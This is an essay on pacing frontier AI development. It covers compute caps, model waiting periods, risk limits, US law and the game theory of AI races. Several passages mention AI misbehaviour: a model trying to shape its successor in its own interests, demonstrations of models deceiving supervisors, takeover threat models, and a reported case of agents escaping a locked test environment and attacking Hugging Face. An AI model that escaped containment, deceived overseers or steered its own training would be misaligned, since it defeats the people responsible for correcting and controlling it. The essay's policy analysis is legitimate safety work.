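The most detailed attempt so far comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026 it published AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for pacing. The group wrote its proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative. It and its colleagues measure progress against three milestones:

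- **Automated Coder:** AI so good at programming that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using it.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can do all of a company's AI research.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and so could automate nearly all white-collar work.

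The forecasters use "takeoff" for the period after AI begins to automate its own development, when they expect progress to accelerate just as mistakes become more dangerous. They are confident that the government should aggressively limit the pace of AI development by about the time of the Automated Coder milestone. In August they disagreed about whether it should start immediately, partly because their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They all supported trying a milder limit right away.

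As a stopgap, the government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a pause. The longer-lasting mechanisms would let some research continue.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A frontier company divides its compute among serving customers, doing safety research and making its models more capable. AI Futures Project suggests the law could require at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Progress would slow because companies need compute to train models, test ideas and run the AI agents that increasingly do the research. But the companies could still earn money from their existing models.

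Outside or government auditors would check the shares, ideally with as much access as a privileged employee. They would have to verify that customers were genuine, because a company could sell access to a friendly firm, have it generate training data with the model, and buy the data back. A company could also train new models on its customers' conversations. To prevent both, the AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything saved from serving customers.

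Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and because a regulator knows less about the work than the company does. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that hid capabilities research in its safety share would then pay for the compute and let its competitors use the results.

Publication might also make the safety research less useful. A company might keep its best models and methods out of its experiments for fear of leaking them, and end up studying systems that no longer resemble the ones it sells. So the group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the minimum toward 25% once the rules seemed to work. Even then,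 the group assumes in its modelling that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them.

Compute for safety research could arguably come from customers rather than from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model in which a regulator limits both how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. Within those limits, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduced the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%. This was within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

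These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works and on the limits placed on delay, so they don't show that slowing down is useless. They do suggest that guaranteeing customers a high minimum of compute has a drawback, because some of that compute could have gone to safety.

### Waiting periods and older models

Another kind of rule restricts which models a company can use in its research. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a stricter rule, under which only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research.

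Both rules slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every three months. With no restriction, it can use each model immediately to help build the next. With a nine-month rule, its researchers must use a model three generations old. The rule has little effect if AI isn't much help with research, and a larger effect if each generation is far more helpful than the last. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid therefore have little reason to object to the rule, since they expect it to change very little.

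The delay also gives people time to discover problems before a model can interfere with the training of its successor. A company could sell the model during the wait, so the public might see what it can do before the company uses it for research, rather than afterward, as often happens now.

Auditors would need to know when each model finished training, examine what the company then used it for, and decide which tasks counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be sensible, but a company could hide other research by labeling it as either. It could also run the newer model on chips that the auditors didn't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on research could be evaded this way, so even a rule about models needs a reliable account of compute.

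### A cap on research compute, with a tax below it

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research directly, for example at 15% of a company's compute. This is simpler than setting two minimums because the company can divide the rest as it likes. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

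A company would log every job on its chips and convert the hours into a common unit, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. It would classify each job, counting anything that improved capabilities as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the records.

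Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on their website of the same name that their basic method wouldn't withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They worry most about research on outside compute and about companies misclassifying their work, which can happen without anyone consciously lying. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

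A cap by itself gives companies no reason to stay below the maximum. The government could add a progressive tax, with a rate that rises with the share of compute a company spends on capabilities research. It might charge nothing on the first 5% of compute, a moderate rate on the next 5%, and a very high rate from there up to a 15% cap. Experiments would then cost more as a company's share rose, and companies would drop the least valuable ones first. But a tax relies on the same accounts as a cap, so companies could cheat in the same ways. It would also do little to restrain a company whose investors were happy to pay, which is a reason to keep the cap as well.

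How much a cap matters depends on whether compute or researchers' labour is the tighter limit on progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stayed the same, halving research compute would cut the rate of progress by about 27%. Reducing research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the rate. The real effect would probably be larger, because AI agents supply much of the labour and also need compute.

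METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the share is less than half after accounting for the extra compute a company would buy as its researchers became more productive. If this is right, a cap on compute would restrict one of the main causes of the acceleration. But the result comes from a simple model, and researchers could adapt to a shortage of compute in ways the model doesn't capture.

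### A maximum level of risk

All three rules limit progress as a proxy for danger. AI Futures Project also described a rule that would limit danger directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company whose average estimate exceeded the maximum allowed would have to slow down or improve its safeguards, while one with strong evidence of safety could continue.

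In the group's example, AI would take 18 months to go from Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group supposed that regulation could lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calculated that, with three frontier companies, this would mean an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

The total is much larger than 1% because each company takes the risk again every month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore:

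1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

This is close to the group's 40%. The same method implies a monthly risk of about 2.5% per company at full speed, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by a little more than half.

However, a monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk. If safety work stretched the 18 months to three years and every company stayed at its 1% limit, the total would rise to about 66%. To keep it at 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to just under half a percent. A slower takeoff is safer only if the drop in monthly risk more than offsets the additional months. The example also spreads the risk evenly, although the AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones.

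The group calls the limit "enormously high". The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. The proposed limit of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high. An AI failure could also permanently disempower or kill everybody. The group proposes the limit anyway because it thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

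The estimates would be hard to check. Until a catastrophe happens, an assessor who puts the risk at 0.8% looks as good as one who puts it at 5%. Companies would press for the lower figure, and a government could pressure assessors in order to punish a company it disliked. It is also unclear what the assessors would be predicting, since a takeover might happen gradually. They could define a takeover as the point at which a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as a much more obvious event that would come far too late.

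### Compute limits or safety cases

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system. A fixed cap on compute slows progress mostly early in takeoff, but the group thought extra time would be more valuable later, when the dangers were greater and capable AI could help with safety research. A cap also treats careful and careless research alike. If a company caught a model trying to shape the next one in its own interests, the company should stop using the model until there was a remedy, rather than continue more slowly. Rules based on safety cases could require this, and could also reward a company for choosing an expensive design that people can understand.

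By 30 November, one of the group's members was arguing against this approach for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a version in which a company must halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy.

Westover's main objection is that such a case is hard to make for any model capable enough to be dangerous. Without a settled method, auditors would have to rely on contestable judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, leaving companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

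Westover also thinks that looking only at deployment misses other dangers. Thieves could steal a company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never released one. A company that waits for clear danger might also stop too late because it overestimates how quickly it can stop. Slowing down now would give other companies and countries better evidence of its intentions than a promise to stop later. As an interim measure, he would ban the use of models less than six months old in AI research, or limit compute for such research to between zero and 10% of the end-of-2026 level.

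The change is smaller than it first appears. The August proposal already warned that assessors might be incompetent or biased and that the system would need more preparation. Westover still wants governments to develop the science of risk assessment and use it to decide how fast AI should advance. The two positions differ mostly on whether there is time to build trustworthy assessors before they have to make difficult decisions. On present evidence, Westover's position is stronger, because a regulator can begin counting chips without first agreeing on the probability of human extinction.

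Even under a cap on compute, a company with only 15% of its compute for capabilities research could still build something dangerous, though more slowly, and the cap can't identify it. That is why Amodei's proposal to block particular models is attractive. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would also rather restrict the models a company uses internally than reallocate its compute. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, and would ideally use both. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as AI takes over the research. They consider the two close enough that people should push for whichever is politically easier.

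### What American law would allow

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to slow down, and that doing so would take little preparation. It accepts that some of its proposals, and a new agency with power to compel audits, might need approval from Congress. It also mentions controlling the supply of compute through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

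Stretching an old law this far would be risky. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. A cap on research at some of the world's most valuable companies, based on a statute that never mentions AI, would be easy to challenge on both grounds.

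A new statute would provide firmer authority, but it could take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. After Congress acts, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which often takes more than a year. Companies can then sue, and a judge can suspend the rule during the case. Congress could save time by writing the first limits into the law itself and letting an agency tighten them, much as Amodei suggests for the waiting period. Numerical limits on compute or the age of a model might also be easier to defend in court than an assessor's estimate of existential risk, which a company could attack as arbitrary.

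States can act without waiting for Congress, although Congress could override (or "preempt") their laws. Amodei opposes broad preemption. He argues, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that states can exceed. He adds that companies that meet the standard should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

California legislators took up the idea of a speed limit in December 2026. State Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and delay their use of new models in that research, starting in April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the delay. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports the bill but describes several ways around it. Both restrictions cover only models trained with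 more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because training methods keep improving, a new model below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger ones the law would permit. A developer could also leave the research to a start-up, which could use the newest models freely and share what it learned with the developer.

The bill's penalties are fines, which only the state's attorney general could seek. Independent checks of the companies' compute accounts wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. In the AI Futures Project's example, going from Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed also takes 18 months.

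## The case for getting every party to recognise the danger

A speed limit on AI development needs inspectors, because a company that thinks the limit is pointless will look for ways around it. But a company that expected its next model to kill its own staff would hold back without being inspected. This is the selfish restraint in Grace's example of sand, and it would work even in a secret laboratory or in a country that had signed no treaty.

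Few dangers give people as strong a reason to hold back as losing control of a superintelligence. A country that burns coal gets all the electricity but suffers only a small share of the climate damage, so it can accept the science and keep burning. Somebody who lost control of a superintelligence would suffer as badly as anyone else. Grace (2026) therefore argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI isn't clearly an arms race, meaning that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish person.

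A campaign to spread awareness of the danger would also have to reach fewer people than most public campaigns do, since only a few companies and governments can afford to build frontier models. But it would have to reach nearly all of these developers, and more groups will be able to build dangerous models as chips and training methods improve.

Many people who build AI don't expect it to kill them. Others fear it, but think a rival will build it if they don't. In game theory terms, whether they should still hold back depends on what kind of game they are playing.

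### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which both players would rather cooperate than both defect, but each does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Explaining this to the players doesn't help, because they defect even when they understand the result, so they need an enforceable agreement.

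Axios's reason was that any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That is also true in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. The difference is that a hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag wants to wait too. Which game the AI race is depends on what a developer would want to do if its rival had really stopped.

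Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading.

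Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so take some illustrative ones. A world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.5, a mixed one 0.75, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. If both hold back, your expected score is 90% of 0.75, or 0.675. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
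|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, you should too, because 0.675 is more than 0.5. If the rival rushes, you should rush, because 0.35 is more than 0.2. This is a stag hunt, and no treaty with penalties is needed to make holding back worthwhile. You need only enough confidence in the other side. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, you should do the same when:

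0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 46%. The worse life under the rival would be, the more confidence you need. If you thought a world led by the rival was no better than extinction, the figure would rise to about 59%.

Carlsmith warns that expectations of a race can be self-fulfilling. If American leaders say that China will obviously race, Chinese leaders have more reason to expect America to race, and to race too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it.

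### What awareness would have to change

A much less worried party might put the risk of extinction at 5% if anyone rushes and 1% if neither does, but value the outcomes in the same way. Rushing is then its best move whatever its rival does. If its rival holds back, it scores 0.95 by rushing and 0.74 by holding back; if its rival rushes, the scores are 0.71 and 0.48.

Two such parties are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would slightly prefer that both held back (0.74) to a race (0.71), so they might both accept a law or treaty, but neither would hold back without one. But with these figures, a party that thought it had more than about a 56% chance of finishing first would prefer the race.

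To change this party's mind without a law, somebody would have to persuade it that rushing is far more dangerous than it believes. If it still put the risk with both sides holding back at 1%, its estimate of the risk from rushing would have to rise from 5% to about 26% before it wanted to hold back, and even then it would need to be almost certain that its rival was cautious. If it put the risk from rushing at 80% and the risk with both sides holding back at 10%, it would need only about 10% confidence that its rival was cautious. Strong fear of the technology can therefore make up for a lack of trust.

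These thresholds depend on how bad extinction seems compared with how good it would be to win. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher derives a simple rule for when a race between equals turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt:

*p*(doom) > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Here *W* is how much better winning is than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and *D* is how much worse losing control is than that world. If the loss is as large as the gain, the crossover is at 50%. If the loss is nine times as large, the crossover is at 10%. In the example above it is about three times as large, which is why the sceptic's estimate has to change so much.

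Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by this rule they could be in either game, depending on their values. Someone might accept all the evidence of danger and still find victory very attractive. One reader of the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an ageing leader live more or less forever instead of dying.

One unconvinced party can also give the others a reason to rush. Suppose your country accepts Carlsmith's figures but knows that its rival is the sceptic. The rival will rush whatever your country does, so your country still does better by rushing (0.35) than by holding back (0.2), and convincing it of the danger has achieved nothing. Carlsmith accepts that a party with false beliefs or unusual values could make the real situation worse than either textbook game.

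### Why it isn't enough for everyone to believe it

Two parties that both fear AI can still end up racing if each thinks the other doesn't fear it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a class whose teacher will be late. Every student knows this, which makes it mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Now every student also knows that the others know, knows that the others know *that*, and so on without end. The announcement has made the teacher's lateness common knowledge, even though every student already knew about it.

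In a stag hunt, it matters what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose you learn that your rival is as frightened of AI as you are, but you suspect it still thinks you are a sceptic. If so, it will expect you to rush and will rush itself, so you should rush too. If you send a private message to correct the mistake, you have to wonder whether it arrived and whether your rival knows that you know it arrived. A joint public announcement deals with all these doubts at once.

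The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how hard coordination can be with a game about e-mail. Two friends want to meet at whichever of two restaurants has their favourite chef that evening, and one of the restaurants is very expensive to visit alone. Only one friend knows where the chef is. If the chef is at the expensive restaurant, this friend sends an e-mail, and their computers automatically confirm every message, including each confirmation, until one gets lost. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational players would still choose the cheaper restaurant after any finite number of confirmations, as if nobody had sent a message.

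Real people would surely go to the other restaurant after two or three confirmations. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the paradox comes from assuming that the players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. If each thinks the other might not be perfectly rational, they can coordinate after a few messages. Governments and companies probably don't need strict common knowledge either, but they need to be reasonably confident about one another's beliefs at several levels. That is easier to achieve in public than through a series of private assurances.

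Common knowledge of the danger doesn't determine what anyone will do. In the example based on Carlsmith's figures, two fully informed countries that each expect the other to race will both race, and each will be acting sensibly given what the other does. For both to hold back, each must also expect the other to do so.

This may be what the heads of the leading companies lack. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could not simply agree to pause, since all four say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She suspects they aren't trying very hard, and wonders whether none of them has the Chinese leader's phone number. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, so they almost certainly know that the others have heard the warning, but they may still doubt whether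 the others mean it and whether any of them would really stop. The antitrust risk described above gives them another reason to avoid discussing a pause.

A party could make its intentions clearer by publicly promising to hold back if named rivals do the same. It loses little if the rivals refuse, but this also means that a party that expects a refusal can make the promise insincerely.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

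Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks greater awareness would make international restraint harder. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which he argues that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. He calls hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break away and race to superintelligence. This objection is serious because it is hard to explain how dangerous a technology is without explaining how powerful it is.

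Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the same power makes the race self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even its enemies' nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else would follow from them.

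If the assumptions were true, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They would have good reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The United States might be safe if its rivals hadn't realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might try to hide the project, but its size would make that extremely hard. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

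If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and the project has sped up both sides. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. For one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

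Even if the United States won the race to superintelligence and kept control of the system, it could lose the democracy it was racing to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, particularly if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

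Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each side should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They argue that verification could therefore be far from perfect, though they chose the numbers to illustrate the structure of the game, not to estimate the real payoffs.

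Another of their examples shows how the conclusion could fail. An American government believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers a Chinese victory no better than extinction, so it builds the system, knowingly taking a 10% chance of killing everyone. More awareness of that risk would not change its mind. It would have to fear a Chinese victory less or think China less likely to build superintelligence.

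*The Manhattan Trap* answers people who want to race for a decisive weapon, but its argument applies less to those who expect AI to improve gradually and just want their country to stay ahead. It also gives a reason to be careful about spreading alarm, because a government that believes a rival's data centre threatens its existence may bomb that data centre instead of closing its own.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad the danger must look before a pause is in a country's interest. It compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe victory, and assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between equals, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. If catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad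 as winning safely is good, pausing is in each country's interest as long as the other pauses too. Pausing while the other races is in a country's interest only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, whether a country should pause depends on whether it trusts the other to do the same.

The thresholds for pausing diverge if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause, even if its rival races, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing until that ratio reaches 3.6. At a ratio of 2, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it could happen even if both countries fully understand the danger. The outlook may be better if the follower is weak or only moderately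 hostile. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis published by GovAI, such a follower would not use a risky technology unless it caught up with the leader.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries face the same cost, and they leave differences in belief to future work. If a campaign persuaded only the leading country, the two countries' beliefs would be further apart than in the model.

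### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that information can increase the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses its level of precautions, from none (0) to complete safety (1). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance.

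A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing to another team ranges from 1, the same as winning, when the teams have no hostility toward each other, to 0 when their hostility is at its maximum.

Take two teams with maximum hostility, whose capabilities can fall anywhere in a range twice as wide as the advantage from dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster depends on what they know:

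| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about who is ahead gains too little from taking fewer precautions to justify the risk. When both teams' capabilities are public, the teams may discover that they are close. The leader then knows that its rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, so it takes fewer as well. At maximum hostility, the leader's level of safety equals its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.3 has a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

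However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when hostility is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Reducing hostility helps in every case. In the example above, halving it cuts the chance of disaster from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

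The original model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck and view openness more favourably. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Public knowledge can make close rivals reckless, but it can also show rivals who are far apart that racing is not worthwhile.

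The Manhattan Project shows how much ignorance of a rival's progress can matter. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the American government continued without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

These results all concern knowledge of a rival's progress. The teams in the models already know exactly how much each missing precaution adds to the risk, so the models don't show that people become more reckless when they learn how dangerous AI is. A sceptical team that learned of the danger would have a reason to take more precautions.

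Knowledge of the danger is much harder to separate from knowledge of rivals' progress in practice than in a theoretical model. In April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The announcement warned of what AI could do to the world's computers, but it also showed every competitor how far Anthropic had got.

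### How to make the danger common knowledge

The International AI Safety Report is the most official attempt to establish a shared view of the evidence. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts write it, advised by a panel drawn from some thirty countries, including the United States and China. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

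Such a report can make the evidence common knowledge. Each government has the same document and knows that the others have it, so none can easily claim to have had no warning. The report also makes experts' disagreement common knowledge. The first edition explained that some experts found a loss of control implausible while others thought it likely, so sceptical ministers can quote it as easily as worried ones. And the report's existence doesn't show that any leader has read it, let alone believes it.

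Governments went slightly further in the Bletchley Declaration, which Roussel and colleagues count as a sign of rising concern about AI. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a text that raised the possibility of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Signing showed that a government was willing to acknowledge the danger in front of its rivals, but not how likely it thought the harm was. Whether a government puts the risk at 5% or 50% could decide whether it races.

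Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific. They began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

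These meetings can make it common knowledge that respected scientists in both countries fear the same things. Without that knowledge, each side can more easily dismiss the other's warnings as a trick to slow it down. Published statements do more to create this common knowledge than private conversations, although people may speak more honestly in private. But Yao does not control China's data centres, and an American official can't tell from his signature what the Chinese leadership believes.

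Demonstrations may persuade people who distrust experts. Researchers can show an audience a model deceiving its supervisor or breaking into a computer, and everyone in the room can see that the others have seen it too. But people may reasonably object that the researchers set up an artificial situation to provoke the behaviour. A demonstration is more convincing if rivals can repeat it with their own models. Using an older model would help limit what the demonstration reveals about frontier models, though a sceptic could then say that newer ones behave better.

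Real incidents are harder to dismiss as artificial than laboratory exercises are. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, its rivals learned that such a failure can happen outside a laboratory exercise. They also knew that regulators and customers had learned this.

Companies have obvious reasons not to publish accounts of their own AI incidents. Aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Reports in a similar system for AI could describe what a model tried to do, which safeguards failed and how people noticed, but leave out the company's name, its training methods and the model's capabilities. That would spread knowledge of the danger while giving away less about who is ahead.

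Who receives the reports also matters. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. If the office kept every report to itself, it would learn more about the danger, but each company would still know only about its own failures and could keep thinking those failures were unusual.

AI might eventually spread awareness of the danger. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines a world in which almost everyone consults good AI advisers about the risks. People would realise that others were getting similar advice, and a large majority would openly turn against the race to superintelligence. This is speculative, and people would have to trust advice about the dangers of AI from products made by the companies in the race.

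## The case that AI's course cannot be steered much, tested against history

Some people in the industry think AI will develop in much the same way whatever people decide. If they are right, rules and warnings can do little. Their view is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and societies mostly adapt to it. Scholars tend to use the term as an insult, but the idea has a respectable theory behind it.

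The theory starts from competition among many countries that each choose freely which technologies to adopt. Some choices make a country richer or better armed, and countries that choose differently lose wars or markets until they copy the winners or disappear. After a few centuries the survivors look much alike, although each made its own decisions. A historian can therefore be right that arguments, accidents and stubborn individuals shaped one country over ten years, even though nearly all countries ended up with guns over five hundred.

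Japan fits both descriptions. The writer Kevin Kelly says on his blog The Technium that the Japanese retreated from making complex firearms for two centuries and perfected their swords instead. He considers such reversals exceedingly rare, and historians dispute how complete this one was. For most of that time Japan was at peace and nearly closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan was soon buying modern guns.

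### The argument, premise by premise

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply a strong version of determinism to AI. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their argument goes roughly like this:

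1. Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites exist, often in several places at once.
2. Competition rewards whoever adopts them.
3. When a technology offers a large, quick advantage and has no substitute, the gain from breaking ranks is so great that somebody will.
4. Deliberate effort therefore changes little.

Barnett and colleagues support the first premise with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows this pattern too. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that there wasn't enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years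 later, in 2022.

The rest of the argument depends most on whether a technology has substitutes. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than the alternatives, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They expect AI to be even harder to restrict because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

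They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anybody a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They also accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, but they think humanity can't forgo it entirely.

### The money behind AI

The competitive pressure on AI is now visible in company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It finds that the largest single data centres have grown faster, with the record rising from the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

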